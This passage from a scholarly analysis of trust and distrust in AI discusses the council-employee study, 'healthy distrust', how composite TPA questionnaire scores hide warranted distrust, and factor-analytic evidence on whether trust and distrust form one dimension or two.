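The most promising case for trust and distrust coexisting involves a conflict between judgement and feeling. Suppose a patient knows that her doctor has an outstanding record and believes that his diagnosis is right. But another doctor once misdiagnosed her sister, and she feels dread whenever she takes the tablets he prescribed. Visitors to a tall building can feel a similar conflict when they step onto a glass floor that they know is safe. The patient's belief and her dread concern the same diagnosis at the same moment, so dividing the domain further would not obviously separate them.

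Her dread is less clearly distrust. She does not confidently expect the diagnosis to be wrong, so by the definition in the 1998 article she does not distrust it. Yet the article also lists fear among the typical expressions of distrust. If distrust is an expectation, she trusts the diagnosis despite being afraid. If distrust can be a feeling that persists against a person's better judgement, she both trusts and distrusts the diagnosis.

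### Distinct, independent or coexisting

Three claims about trust and distrust need separate evidence: that they are distinct, that they are independent, and that they can coexist. Writers on the subject often treat these as the same claim.

Two states are distinct if each is more than the absence of the other. Hot and cold, for example, are distinct in this sense, although nothing is both at once.

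Two quantities are statistically independent if knowing one doesn't help you predict the other. Height and weight are distinct but not independent, since taller people tend to be heavier. Lewicki, McAllister and Bies call trust and distrust independent but also linked, so they presumably mean only that one can change without an equal and opposite change in the other.

Trust and distrust coexist if one person trusts and distrusts the same thing at once. This can happen even if the two are negatively correlated across people. For example, most people who trust a bank might not distrust it at all, while a minority both trust and distrust it strongly.

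Scharowski and colleagues describe the theory that trust and distrust involve different emotions, such as hope and fear, and say this suggests that the two may be orthogonal, or uncorrelated. But different emotions are evidence only that trust and distrust are distinct, and distinct things can still be correlated. In their own experiment, in which 1,485 people rated videos of chatbots and self-driving cars, trust and distrust scores had a correlation of −0.70, so people who trusted the AI more tended to distrust it less. The videos contributed to this, because they showed the AI behaving either well or badly, which would move trust and distrust in opposite directions. Still, the result doesn't support the claim that the two are independent.

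### Trust and distrust among council employees

To test the 1998 framework directly, Saunders and colleagues studied two British local councils that were reorganising under pressure from central government. One, which they call County, had kept its employees informed and made no compulsory redundancies. The other, District, had made compulsory redundancies, and its senior managers admitted they had communicated little.

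The researchers gave each participant 49 cards, each naming a feeling, and asked which feelings they had about the changes at work. One card read "trusting" and another "distrustful", and others named feelings that the framework associates with trust or distrust, such as "hopeful" and "vigilant". The researchers did not mention trust beforehand. Participants first set aside the feelings they did not have, then picked out those they felt strongly, and finally chose the three they felt most strongly. They then explained their choices in an interview of about an hour.

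The researchers excluded 8 of the 64 participants who had talked about more than one party, for example by explaining their lack of trust in a line manager and their distrust of the whole organisation. The other 56 were distributed as follows, where "weak" means they felt trust or distrust to some extent and "high" means they felt it strongly or most strongly.

| | No distrust | Weak distrust | High distrust |
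|---|---|---|---|
| No trust | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| Weak trust | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| High trust | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody reported both high trust and high distrust, although this combination was supposed to be common in working life. If one in ten employees had felt both strongly, a random sample of 56 would have missed them all only about 3 times in 1,000. The result is stronger evidence because the study did not limit people to one domain. Employees could have trusted their council over pay and distrusted it over redundancies, which is the kind of mixture in Lewicki's examples.

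The sample was small, however, and contained only non-manual staff, mostly in junior and middle positions. The method may also have discouraged mixed answers, since people who have just called themselves trusting may be reluctant to call themselves distrustful too.

The figures are also evidence against independence. Of the 56 participants, 27 felt some trust and 19 felt some distrust. If the two were independent, about 9 people (27 × 19 / 56) should have felt both, but only 1 did. Part of the gap comes from combining the two councils, because 17 of the 19 who felt distrust worked at District. Saunders and colleagues still conclude that trust and distrust are "independent constructs" that rarely coexist. They seem to mean that a person can lack one without having the other.

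The 11 people who felt neither trust nor distrust support that weaker claim but, like the passenger on the train, they also fit a single scale with a neutral zone. All but one of the other participants fit that scale too, because they had either no trust or no distrust.

Saunders and colleagues also take the interviews as evidence that trust and distrust are distinct. Trusting employees spoke of opportunities and of confidence in how the council treated them. Distrustful ones feared for their jobs and thought senior managers had made up their minds before consulting anyone. This shows that distrust at the councils was more than a lack of enthusiasm. It is weaker evidence for separate scales, because the comparison is between different people. People at opposite ends of a single scale can also talk about different things, just as they talk about shade in a heatwave and coats in a frost even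 though temperature is one scale.

Some feelings did not match the attitude that the framework assigns them to. It treats vigilance as a sign of distrust, but 9 of the 10 highly trusting employees said they felt vigilant. One explained that he watched for opportunities to advance his work. Another said he trusted his colleagues but held "a little back just to make sure". Hope is supposed to go with trust, but 5 of the 11 employees with weak distrust and no trust felt hopeful. A researcher who counted every vigilant person as distrustful would have found many more cases of trust and distrust coexisting, but most of those people had said they felt no distrust.

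Only one participant, a manager at District, reported both trust and distrust, each only to some extent. She thought the council had treated people fairly and kept redundancies to a minimum, but she was uneasy because it sometimes held back information. If the council's treatment of her during the changes counts as one domain, she both trusted and distrusted it in that domain. If redundancies and communication are separate domains, she trusted the council in one and distrusted it in the other. Saunders and colleagues say they cannot decide between these readings from a single example. More examples would not help unless researchers first settled what counts as one domain.

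## How does a single trust score hide warranted distrust?

Most AI systems do some things well and others badly, so even people who find a system useful often have good reason to distrust part of what it does. They may also have reason to distrust the organisation that uses it. Researchers who summarise a person's attitude in one number can miss this distrust, partly because they use a single scale and partly because they average different attitudes together.

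### Grounds for distrust

The simplest reason to distrust an output is that it looks wrong. Peters's (2025) doctoral thesis in psychology, *Healthy Distrust in the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, describes his web search for synonyms of "aligns well", for which the search engine's AI summary gave German translations instead. He had reason to ignore that answer, but one bad answer is weak evidence about the next. Someone who has repeatedly received false references from a chatbot has reason to distrust the next one before checking it.

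To distrust an output for a good reason, a person has to trust something else. Paaßen and colleagues give the example of a doctor who doubts an AI system's diagnosis because it doesn't fit her experience of the disease. A computer scientist with no medical knowledge might doubt the same diagnosis because he notices a flaw in the image the system analysed. The doctor trusts her experience, and the computer scientist trusts his understanding of how such systems go wrong.

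People also have reason to distrust a system when they use it for something it handles badly. In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, a program that classifies medical samples may do well on samples like those it learned from and badly on samples with rare features. The task seems the same in both cases, so a doctor who knew only the program's average accuracy would not know when to be wary. The problem is worse with chatbots because people use them for many things that nobody trained or tested them to do.

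A system may also work well for some people and badly for others. Paaßen and colleagues mention face recognition, which has been less accurate for some combinations of gender and skin colour than for others. They point out that white people can use such systems without noticing that they are trusting the developers to have chosen suitable training data. People whom the system keeps failing to recognise notice this at once.

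### Healthy distrust

Distrust can be reasonable even when a system works as its designers intended. Paaßen and colleagues imagine a health insurer that uses an AI system to estimate each customer's risk of future illness. The insurer then raises premiums for customers whose estimated risk is high, or refuses to cover them. Independent agencies have certified that the system meets many requirements, but a customer would probably still distrust it.

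Paaßen and colleagues suggest several reasons she might be right to do so. The insurer can charge her more if the system overestimates her risk. She also has little idea how the system reaches its estimate, and perhaps no machine should make a decision that matters so much to her.

Not knowing how the system works is a reason not to trust it, but not by itself a reason to expect bad treatment. The objection to machines making such decisions would apply even if she knew exactly what this one would do, so it is closer to a moral objection than to an expectation of bad treatment. The insurer's financial interest is the clearest reason to distrust the system.

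Paaßen and colleagues think this interest could justify her distrust even if the insurer does not overestimate anyone's risk. Such distrust is reasonable, but it isn't warranted in the sense of matching real untrustworthiness. Similarly, someone selling a car might reasonably doubt a dealer's low valuation and later learn that it was fair.

The customer's distrust may still be warranted in another respect, because she could lose her insurance even if the estimate is perfectly accurate. If her distrust is about whether the system serves her interests, it is warranted, because the insurer doesn't use the system for that purpose, and a certificate of accuracy doesn't change that.

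Paaßen and colleagues explain the customer's position using Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger. A possible harm is a risk if it would result from a person's own decision, and a danger if it comes from outside. A sixteenth-century sailor who knew about pirates and chose to cross the Atlantic took a risk, but a slave forced to make the same voyage was in danger. Inventions can turn dangers into risks. Once umbrellas are easy to buy, anyone who goes out without one takes the risk of getting wet.

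The insurer takes a risk when it decides to use the system, while its customers face a danger. Luhmann connects trust only with risk, so Paaßen and colleagues conclude that it is meaningless to expect people in the customer's position to trust the system. Those people can instead be critical of the organisations that use it. Jacovi and colleagues apply a similar condition in an example about credit scores. A loan officer who relies on the scores risks lending to someone who will not repay. Jacovi and colleagues also discuss whether the loan applicant trusts the system, but only for the case in which she has a choice about its use.

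This restriction on trust seems too strict, since young children trust parents they did not choose. But it points to a problem with questionnaires. Researchers often define trust as a willingness to rely. Asking a customer how willing she is to rely on a system makes little sense if the insurer will apply it to her anyway, but she can still say whether she expects it to harm her.

Paaßen and colleagues use the term "healthy distrust" for cases like hers. They define distrust as a careful or negative stance, partly rational and partly emotional, towards a particular way of using AI in a particular social setting, and call it healthy when it is appropriate and desirable. Whether it is healthy to distrust the risk-scoring system therefore depends on who uses it and for what. If a clinic used the same system to offer people earlier screening, its patients might have no reason to distrust it.

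Peters and Visser use the term "healthy distrust" more narrowly, to describe users who are critical of an AI system's outputs without being outright distrustful of using AI. Peters later sees benefits both in distrust while people are using a system and in critical reflection on whether to use AI for a task.

Paaßen and colleagues discuss several objections to their proposal. One is that distrustful people may forgo useful systems, especially as the definition of distrust includes unease that people cannot explain. It is also unclear how long an institution should wait for this unease to pass. Paaßen and colleagues reply that past cases of discrimination, data theft and surveillance make some delay worthwhile. Another objection is that many people lack the knowledge to distrust a system for good reasons, or the power to act on their distrust, since an employer or a welfare office may require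 them to use the system anyway.

The reply about delay supports caution in general but does not help distinguish healthy unease from prejudice. Paaßen and colleagues come closer to a test when they suggest judging distrust by its basis, such as the doctor's experience of a disease. This would be hard to do when a person cannot name any basis for their unease.

### What the composite score leaves out

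The TPA scale has seven trust items and five distrust items. People answer each on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Let *T* be a person's average answer to the trust items and *D* her average answer to the distrust items. Many researchers combine the two into a composite score. They first reverse each distrust answer by subtracting it from 8, so that 7 becomes 1 and 1 becomes 7, and then average all twelve numbers. The composite score *S* is therefore

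*S* = (7*T* + 5(8 − *D*)) / 12

Suppose three people rate the same chatbot on a scale with both trust and distrust items. The first knows almost nothing about the chatbot and gives low answers to every item. The second is undecided and chooses the middle of the scale for every item. The third, an experienced user, relies on the chatbot for verse but has received many false references from it. She thinks of the verse when she answers the trust items and of the references when she answers the distrust items.

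| | Trust (*T*) | Distrust (*D*) | Calculation | Composite (*S*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 2 | 1.2 | (14 + 34) / 12 | 4.0 |
| Undecided user | 4 | 4 | (28 + 20) / 12 | 4.0 |
| Experienced user | 6 | 6.8 | (42 + 6) / 12 | 4.0 |

Only the experienced user has strong distrust, and the false references warrant it. But all three people score 4.0, so the composite alone doesn't reveal her distrust. Scharowski and colleagues make a similar point about low scores, which may reflect either distrust or a lack of knowledge. The difference matters to a developer because the newcomer might need information about what the chatbot can do, while the experienced user needs better references.

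Many other pairs of answers also give a score of 4.0. This happens whenever *D* = 1.4*T* − 1.6, so an extra point of trust cancels out an extra 1.4 points of distrust. The trust of someone with that score could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 6.1. Someone who answers "not at all" to all twelve items scores 3.5, while someone who answers "extremely" to all of them scores 4.5. The second person appears more trusting only because the questionnaire has more trust items than distrust items.

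The composite score hides the most about distrust in the middle of the scale, because scores near the ends leave a narrower range of possible distrust. A person can score 6.0 only if her distrust is 3.4 or lower, and 2.0 only if it is 4.6 or higher.

A composite can also hide a change. Suppose a chatbot starts marking references it cannot find in a database. One user finds the chatbot more useful with the marks, so her trust rises from 4 to 5. She also sees for the first time how many of its references are doubtful, so her distrust rises from 2 to 3.4. Her composite is 4.8 before and after, and a researcher might conclude that the marks had no effect on her.

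Peters and Visser consider what might happen if developers gave people a way to spot a chatbot's errors. Trust might fall because people notice more errors, or stay the same because the tool affects only their wariness. It might also rise, because people may be more willing to rely on output they can check. In all three cases, users could have become more wary, and researchers who measured only trust would miss it.

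In some studies the composite would lose little. In the experiment by Scharowski and colleagues, people who watched a chatbot answer correctly had an average trust of 4.57 and an average distrust of 2.31, while those who watched a chatbot give absurd answers averaged 2.00 and 4.81. The composites would be about 5.0 and 2.5, far enough apart to separate the two groups easily. But each video showed a chatbot that was either good or bad at its task. The composite is more misleading when a system is good at some things and bad at others, or when users know little about it.

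The experienced user in the table is an extreme case. None of the council employees whom Saunders and colleagues interviewed reported both strong trust and strong distrust. But a person with a milder mixture, a trust of 5 and a distrust of 5.4, also scores 4.0.

### Not trusting and distrusting

Many AI researchers say they want users to have appropriate trust. Peters and Visser trace this idea to definitions such as a user's ability to know when to trust a system and when not to. They object that "it is not appropriate to trust this" is ambiguous, because it can mean either that a person should have no trust in the system or that she should distrust it.

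Suppose a hospital has a program that recommends drug doses, and nobody has yet tested it on children. A doctor has no reason to trust it with children, but she has no reason to expect bad doses either, so she should wait for the tests. If the tests show that its doses for children are often too high, she should distrust it. Both before and after these results, she shouldn't trust the program with children and should work out their doses herself. But only the test results give her a reason to warn her colleagues or recheck the doses that children have already received.

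Peters and Visser also argue that lowering people's trust is a poor way to prevent overreliance, because people then rely less on good advice as well as bad. Suppose the program makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a doctor cannot tell them apart. If she follows 90% of them at random, she follows about 72 right ones and 18 wrong ones. If her trust then falls and she follows only 60%, she follows about 48 right ones and 12 wrong ones. She makes 6 fewer mistakes of overreliance but 24 more of underreliance, and 80% of the recommendations she follows are still right.

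Now suppose she learns that the program is unreliable for patients with kidney disease. They account for 25 of the recommendations, 15 of which are wrong. She distrusts the program for these patients and works out their doses herself, but follows its other 75 recommendations, of which 70 are right and 5 are wrong. She makes 15 mistakes in total, by following those 5 wrong recommendations and rejecting 10 right ones, compared with 26 when she followed 90% at random and 44 when she followed 60%.

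The same contrast applies to methods for reducing excessive trust. Peters and Visser list several that other researchers have proposed, including examples of a system's failures, a record of its past performance and alarms for likely errors. A record showing that the program is wrong a fifth of the time might make the doctor warier of everything it recommends, whereas an alarm on particular recommendations would give her a reason to be wary of those.

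This is a strong argument for wariness that varies with the quality of the advice, but a weaker one for two dimensions. Lower trust reduces reliance on all the program's recommendations only if it applies to all of them. The doctor could instead have high trust in the program for most patients and a negative score, on the same scale, for patients with kidney disease, which would explain everything she does in the example.

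Peters and Visser could reply that distrust also involves monitoring, which people do before they know which outputs are wrong. The medical researcher looks up every reference, including the ones that seem genuine. Her checking does not prove that she distrusts them, because someone who mostly trusted the references might check them too. Records of which advice people follow are even less informative, since she ends up using a genuine reference whether or not she distrusted it at first. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026), in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, argue that measures of trust and reliance are not enough to capture either appropriate trust or healthy distrust.

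### Separate scores for each task

Defenders of the one-dimensional view can accept that one overall score hides warranted distrust and still keep the single scale if they ask about each task separately. Jacovi and colleagues support this approach, saying that researchers should state which behaviour they mean and that broad trust in a system is built on many specific expectations.

Measuring trust separately for each task recovers much of what a single score hides. Suppose the experienced user completes the questionnaire once about verse and once about references. For verse, her trust is 6.5 and her distrust 1.2, which gives a composite of 6.6. For references, her trust is 1.5 and her distrust 6.4, which gives a composite of 1.5. Her distrust of the references is now obvious, even with the same scoring method. If a researcher averages the two composites, the result is 4.1, and her distrust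 is hidden again.

Even a trust score for a single task can be too broad. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a program that is right half the time, no better than a coin toss, but is more accurate for some groups than for others. Suppose it predicts whether people will repay a loan, and is right for 80% of employees and 20% of self-employed people, with equal numbers in each group. A loan officer who knew only its overall accuracy would have no use for it. One who knew the pattern could trust its predictions for employees and distrust the rest, or even assume the opposite of what it predicts for self-employed people. A separate score for each group would show this pattern without needing a second dimension.

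Averaging over people also hides warranted distrust, even when trust and distrust are scored separately. Suppose a face recognition system works well for 90 of its 100 users and badly for the other 10. The 90 score 6 on trust and 1.5 on distrust, while the 10 score 2 on trust and 6 on distrust. The average composite is 5.8 and the average distrust is just under 2, both of which look excellent. To find the warranted distrust, researchers would have to look at the 10 users separately.

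A distrust score can also combine different complaints. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), a study of posts on the discussion site Reddit, distinguishes seven kinds of distrust, including distrust because a system is incompetent, deceptive or malevolent. Someone who thinks a chatbot is bad at arithmetic could have the same distrust score as someone who thinks its maker is lying about what it does with their data. Another kind on the list is unfamiliarity, and a researcher who counted it as distrust could not tell a newcomer from someone who expects harm, even with separate scores for trust and distrust.

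*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) notes that researchers often treat trust in AI as one overall evaluation, although other research separates judgements of ability, integrity and benevolence. It cites evidence that some interface features affected how benevolent people thought a system was, without a matching change in their views of its ability or integrity. Averaging the three judgements would make that effect look smaller and more general than it was.

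Researchers may also miss the insurance customer's distrust because they never ask about it. Scharowski and colleagues used items such as "I am confident in the AI" in their version of the TPA. A customer who believes that the system calculates her risk correctly might agree, even if she thinks the insurer will use the result against her. If every question were about the system, adding a second dimension or scoring each of the system's tasks separately would not help. Researchers would have to ask about the insurer too, and a single scale would be enough for that.

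Even when the person, task and target are all fixed, a single scale still loses some information. A user who has never asked a chatbot for references and one who has found half of 200 to be false might both choose the middle of a scale from distrust to trust. Separate questions about trust and distrust could distinguish them if the first user gave low answers to both and the second gave moderate answers to both. But the first user might just as easily choose the midpoint for every item because she doesn't know what else to say, and the two would look identical again. A "don't know" option, or a question about how sure they are, would distinguish them more directly than a distrust scale.

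The patient who believes her doctor's diagnosis but dreads taking the tablets is a harder case for the single scale. If her dread counts as distrust, one number cannot represent both her trust and her distrust, however narrowly a researcher defines the task. But her dread comes from another doctor's mistake, not from any fault in her own doctor, so this distrust would not be warranted. In the other cases, more specific questions on a single scale would reveal most of the warranted distrust that an overall score hides.

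Asking all twelve questions about each of 20 uses of a chatbot would require 240 answers from each participant. The researcher would also need to know in advance which uses to ask about. A separate distrust score for the whole system is quicker to obtain. If users report both high trust and high distrust, the researcher can tell that something may be wrong, but not what.

Researchers cannot tell from a questionnaire score alone whether distrust is warranted. A user with a distrust score of 6 may have received false references or may dislike the company that sells the chatbot, so researchers also have to check the references.

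## Do trust questionnaires measure one thing or two?

If trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale, people who firmly agree that an AI system is reliable should just as firmly deny being wary of it. Researchers can check for this pattern with a questionnaire that asks about both, and most have used the Trust between People and Automation (TPA) scale. Its designers concluded that trust and distrust were opposites, but several later studies found that its trust items and distrust items form two separate groups. Two separate attitudes could explain this result, but so could other causes, such as the wording of the items.

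### How the TPA scale was made

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the scale in a journal in 2000. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues had already described the same work in a 1998 report for the US Air Force, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. They objected that earlier researchers had taken their questions from theories of trust and had assumed, without checking, that distrust was the opposite of trust. They wanted to find out from ordinary English speakers which ideas belong to each.

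First, seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged a long list of words from dictionaries, thesauri and older questionnaires, and the researchers cut the list to 96. Next, 120 people from the university rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. Finally, 30 people rated the similarity of every pair among 30 of the words, such as "love" and "sneaky". The researchers grouped similar words into clusters, which they used to write 12 statements about a system.

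The five distrust items describe the system as deceptive, underhanded or likely to do harm, or the user as suspicious or wary of it. The seven trust items describe the system as dependable, reliable, secure or having integrity, or the user as confident in it, able to trust it or familiar with it.

The claim that trust and distrust are opposites comes from the second stage. Each participant rated the words for either trust or distrust. For each word, Jian and colleagues compared one group's average trust rating with another group's average distrust rating. A word like "honesty" was rated close to trust and far from distrust, and a word like "deception" was rated the other way round. On a scale where −1 would mean perfect opposition, the correlation between the two averages was −0.96 for trust in general and −0.95 for both trust between people and trust in automated systems.

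These are correlations across words, not across people. Nobody in this stage judged a particular system or reported how much they trusted anything. The result shows that English speakers take "trust" and "distrust" to have opposite meanings, but it doesn't show that people who trust a system never distrust it. The same method would find that "love" and "hate" are opposites even if everyone both loved and hated the same people, because "adore" is close in meaning to "love" and "loathe" is close to "hate".

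Averaging also makes such correlations stronger. Suppose that half the variation in one person's ratings reflects what the words mean and the other half is chance. Even if trust and distrust were exact opposites in meaning, one person's trust ratings would correlate at only −0.50 with another person's distrust ratings. Averaging over 20 people cancels most of the chance variation, so the correlation would be about −0.95. If Jian and colleagues divided their participants evenly, each of their six groups had 20 people.

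Scharowski and colleagues contrast these figures with the −0.70 they found when people rated AI systems. They present their result as conflicting with the original one, but the two are compatible because the original concerns the meanings of words and theirs concerns people's attitudes.

The original work also gives little information about how people respond to the finished questionnaire. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database (2025), a George Mason University website on questionnaires for human-robot interaction, note that the participants rated words, while the final scale consists of statements. The designers did not report how they turned the words into statements, and the reviewers could not tell whether the designers had tested the statements.

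### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis is a method for estimating how many underlying quantities are needed to explain a set of answers. Suppose a school tests its pupils in addition, subtraction, spelling and punctuation. Pupils who are good at addition also tend to be good at subtraction, and good spellers tend to punctuate well, but skill at addition is much less closely related to skill at spelling. Two abilities, one for numbers and one for writing, would explain these results better than a single ability. Each of these abilities is a factor.

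An item's loading is the strength of its relation to a factor, usually between −1 and 1. If there is only one factor, the correlation between any two items should be the product of their loadings:

*r*₁₂ = *λ*₁ × *λ*₂

So if "reliable" has a loading of 0.9 and "dependable" 0.8, their correlation should be 0.72. If there are two factors, the same rule applies to two trust items or to two distrust items. For one item of each type, the product must also be multiplied by *φ*, the correlation between the factors:

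*r*₁₂ = *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ × *φ*

If the factor correlation *φ* is −1, the factors are perfect opposites and the two-factor model is the same as the one-factor model. The models therefore differ only in *φ*. A better fit with two factors shows that *φ* is not exactly −1, but it could still be −0.9.

In a confirmatory factor analysis, researchers decide in advance which items belong to which factor. A computer then finds the loadings that best reproduce the actual correlations between items, and several fit indices measure how far the reproduced correlations are from the actual ones.

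The SRMR is roughly the typical difference between the actual correlations and the ones the model predicts, so lower is better. The CFI compares the model with a baseline model in which no item is related to any other. A CFI of 0.9 means the model has 90% less misfit than the baseline.

The RMSEA measures misfit in relation to the simplicity of the model:

RMSEA = √((*χ*² − *df*) / (*df* × (*N* − 1)))

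Here *χ*² is the total misfit, *N* is the number of sets of answers, and *df* is the degrees of freedom, which is the number of variances and correlations to explain minus the number of adjustable values in the model. For the TPA's 12 items, *df* is 54 with one factor and 53 with two. Researchers often adjust these indices when the answers do not follow a bell curve, as Scharowski and colleagues did, so published values can differ from what the plain formula gives.

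By a common convention, a model fits well if its SRMR is at most 0.08, its CFI at least 0.95 and its RMSEA below 0.06.

### The evidence for two factors

Spain, Bustamente and Bliss (2008), in *Towards an empirically developed scale for system trust*, were the first to try to validate the TPA, using it for automation. They found one factor for the trust items and another for the distrust items. Scharowski and colleagues later described these factors as independent, while McGrath, Lack and colleagues, in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), described them as correlated.

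In 2023, Perrig, Scharowski and Brühlmann found the same two factors when people rated an AI system that estimated property values. The stakes were low and the system always behaved well, so the study could not show how people answer when an AI gives them reason to distrust it.

Scharowski and colleagues designed their 2025 study to fill this gap. The 1,485 participants, who all lived in the United States, each watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One of the two behaved well and the other badly. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one made errors such as claiming that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one approached a crossing and did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian. After each video, participants completed the TPA with "system" changed to "AI". The researchers pooled the 2,970 sets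 of answers and compared the two models.

| | One factor | Two factors | Usual criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | 0.887 | 0.952 | at least 0.95 |
| SRMR | 0.085 | 0.051 | at most 0.08 |
| RMSEA | 0.157 | 0.103 | below 0.06 |

The one-factor model fails on all three indices. The two-factor model fits clearly better and meets two of the criteria, but its RMSEA is still far too high. Scharowski and colleagues consider its quality acceptable and strongly advise researchers against combining the items into one score. A more cautious reading is that one factor does not fully explain the answers, and two probably don't either.

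The published loadings show where a one-factor model fits poorly. The items "deceptive" and "underhanded" have one-factor loadings of 0.59 and 0.48, which imply a correlation of about 0.28 between them. Their two-factor loadings of 0.74 and 0.68 imply a correlation of about 0.50. The two words mean nearly the same thing, so a correlation of only 0.28 would be surprising.

The item about being familiar with the system fits badly in either model. It loads at 0.49 on the trust factor, while the other trust items load from 0.75 to 0.96. This is not surprising, since a person can be very familiar with a system that keeps failing. In the original word study, "familiarity" had already formed its own cluster.

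McGrath and colleagues obtained similar results with written descriptions instead of videos. In their first study, 270 Americans each read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that had performed well or badly. An exploratory factor analysis, which groups related questionnaire items without specifying the groups in advance, produced two factors. In their second study, another 270 people read about systems that differed in integrity. For example, an assistant for choosing a phone plan either ranked the plans by quality or put those of paying companies first. A two-factor model had a CFI of 0.96 and an RMSEA of 0.09, which was again above the usual limit. The researchers did not report how well a one-factor model would have fitted.

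McGrath and colleagues found two factors but scored all 12 items as one number. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer a set of items, was 0.94. This doesn't establish that the items measure one thing, because alpha can also be high when a questionnaire measures two correlated things, especially if it has many items.

They also developed a short version of the scale, which asks only whether people are confident in the system, find it reliable and can trust it. They chose these items partly because they had the highest correlations with the total score. Seven of the full scale's 12 items are about trust, so this method favoured trust items. Researchers who use the short version cannot measure distrust separately.

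### How strongly are the answers opposed?

Factor analysis shows that the opposition between trust and distrust on the TPA is less than perfect. It matters more how much less.

Random error explains part of the gap between the −0.70 that Scharowski and colleagues found and a perfect −1. People misread items or waver between a 4 and a 5, and this weakens any correlation between their scores. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that is not random error. Using Cronbach's alpha as an estimate, it was 0.94 for trust and 0.88 for distrust. Dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities gives an estimate of what it would be without random error:

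−0.70 / √(0.94 × 0.88) ≈ −0.77

Scharowski and colleagues do not report this figure, but it follows from the ones they do report. It is still some way from −1.

The contrast between good and bad videos, however, strengthened the correlation. The averages for the four groups of answers show how closely trust and distrust moved in opposite directions.

| | Trust | Distrust | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
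| Good chatbot | 4.57 | 2.31 | 6.88 |
| Bad chatbot | 2.00 | 4.81 | 6.81 |
| Good car | 4.10 | 2.90 | 7.00 |
| Bad car | 2.06 | 4.95 | 7.01 |

If trust and distrust were perfect opposites, their average scores would add up to the same total in every group, and they very nearly do. For example, average trust is 2.57 points lower for the bad chatbot than for the good one, and average distrust is 2.50 points higher. So across groups, the two scores behave almost exactly like one scale and its reverse.

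But the two-dimensional view is about individuals, so the better test compares people who watched the same video. Scharowski and colleagues do not report this comparison either, but their group sizes, averages and standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) are enough to calculate it.

The calculation uses the covariance, which measures how much two scores vary together before it is converted to the scale from −1 to 1. A correlation of −0.70 implies an overall covariance of about −2.12. Differences between the averages of the four groups account for −1.34 of this, which leaves −0.78 for differences between people within the groups. The standard deviations within the groups are about 1.26 for trust and 1.33 for distrust, so the correlation within the groups is

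−0.78 / (1.26 × 1.33) ≈ −0.46

Correcting for random error makes this correlation about −0.55, if the error is as large within the groups as in the whole sample. So among people who saw the same video, those with more trust tended to have less distrust, but a person's distrust could not be predicted well from their trust.

This is better evidence for two dimensions than the overall correlation, though part of it may come from the limits of the answer scale. People who watched a bad AI had an average trust score of about 2, on a scale that starts at 1. Many of them must have scored near the bottom, where trust scores could hardly vary even if distrust scores did.

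Oddly, trust and distrust also look like near-perfect opposites when groups are compared but not when individuals are. One possible explanation is that individuals have different habits of answering questionnaires, which average out in groups of more than 700.

### Wording effects

All the TPA's trust items are positive statements about the system or the user's attitude to it, and all its distrust items are negative ones, so the two sets differ in wording as well as subject. If people respond differently to positive and negative statements, a factor analysis could produce two factors even if there is only one attitude.

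Some people, for instance, tend to give high ratings whatever the statement is. Suppose everyone has a single attitude *x*, and a habit *h* that has nothing to do with it. A person's trust score is then *x* + *h*, while her distrust score is −*x* + *h*. If *p* is the share of the variation in each score that comes from the habit, the correlation between the two scores is

*r* = 2*p* − 1

Without the habit, *p* is 0 and the correlation is −1. A correlation of −0.77 requires a *p* of only about 0.12. Within the groups, the corrected correlation of −0.55 requires a *p* of about 0.23. Correcting for random error does not remove this effect, because the habit raises all the items in a set together, which looks like consistency.

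It seems quite possible that a habit accounts for 12% of the variation. It would have to be strong to account for 23%, but other problems with negative items could contribute. *Distrust in (X)AI*, an earlier paper by Scharowski and Perrig, describes several. Some people work out what a questionnaire is about from its first few items and then stop reading closely, so they miss the change from negative to positive statements. Schmitt and Stuits found in 1985 that a separate factor for negative items can appear if just 10% of respondents are careless in this way. Scharowski and colleagues included two items that specified which answer to give and removed participants who answered them wrongly. This would have caught some careless participants, but perhaps not all.

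Even people who answer carefully may not give opposite answers to items that a researcher regards as opposites. Someone with no strong opinion may choose the middle of the scale for all of them, and someone who says she is "not at all" suspicious of a chatbot may not be "extremely" confident in it.

Item order is another difficulty. The TPA's five distrust items originally come first, so an item's position also coincides with whether it is about trust or distrust. In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues examined whether the questionnaire itself biases answers.

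### Self-esteem and mood

Psychologists faced the same problem with Morris Rosenberg's 1965 self-esteem scale. Half of its ten items are favourable, such as one about having good qualities, and half are unfavourable, such as one about having little to be proud of. Factor analyses often found two factors, which might mean that people have separate levels of self-esteem and self-contempt. In 1979 Edward Carmines and Richard Zeller compared how strongly each factor was related to respondents' other characteristics. They found little difference, and concluded that both sets of items measured the same thing, self-esteem, and that the wording had produced the two factors. Some psychologists still defend two dimensions.

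Scharowski and colleagues applied a similar test to the TPA. After each video, participants also completed a mood questionnaire called the PANAS, which has ten words for positive feelings and ten for negative ones. Positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust and −0.17 with distrust. Negative feelings correlated at −0.32 with trust and 0.46 with distrust. If trust and distrust were exact opposites and people answered without bias, the figures in each pair would be the same size. Scharowski and colleagues take the difference as a sign that trust and distrust are distinct.

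But a habit of giving high ratings would produce the same pattern. People with this habit would report more trust, more distrust, and more positive and negative feelings, which would raise every correlation. If the true correlations with positive feelings were 0.29 for trust and −0.29 for distrust, and the habit added 0.12 to each, the measured correlations would be 0.41 and −0.17. The correlations with negative feelings would fit if the true values were −0.39 for trust and 0.39 for distrust, and the habit added 0.07 to each.

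In a third comparison, scores on a questionnaire about participants' trust in the situation shown in the video had a correlation of 0.85 with trust and −0.78 with distrust. As in the other two pairs, the positive correlation is stronger. Two separate attitudes could also explain this pattern, so the test that counted against two dimensions of self-esteem does not settle whether trust and distrust are one dimension or two.

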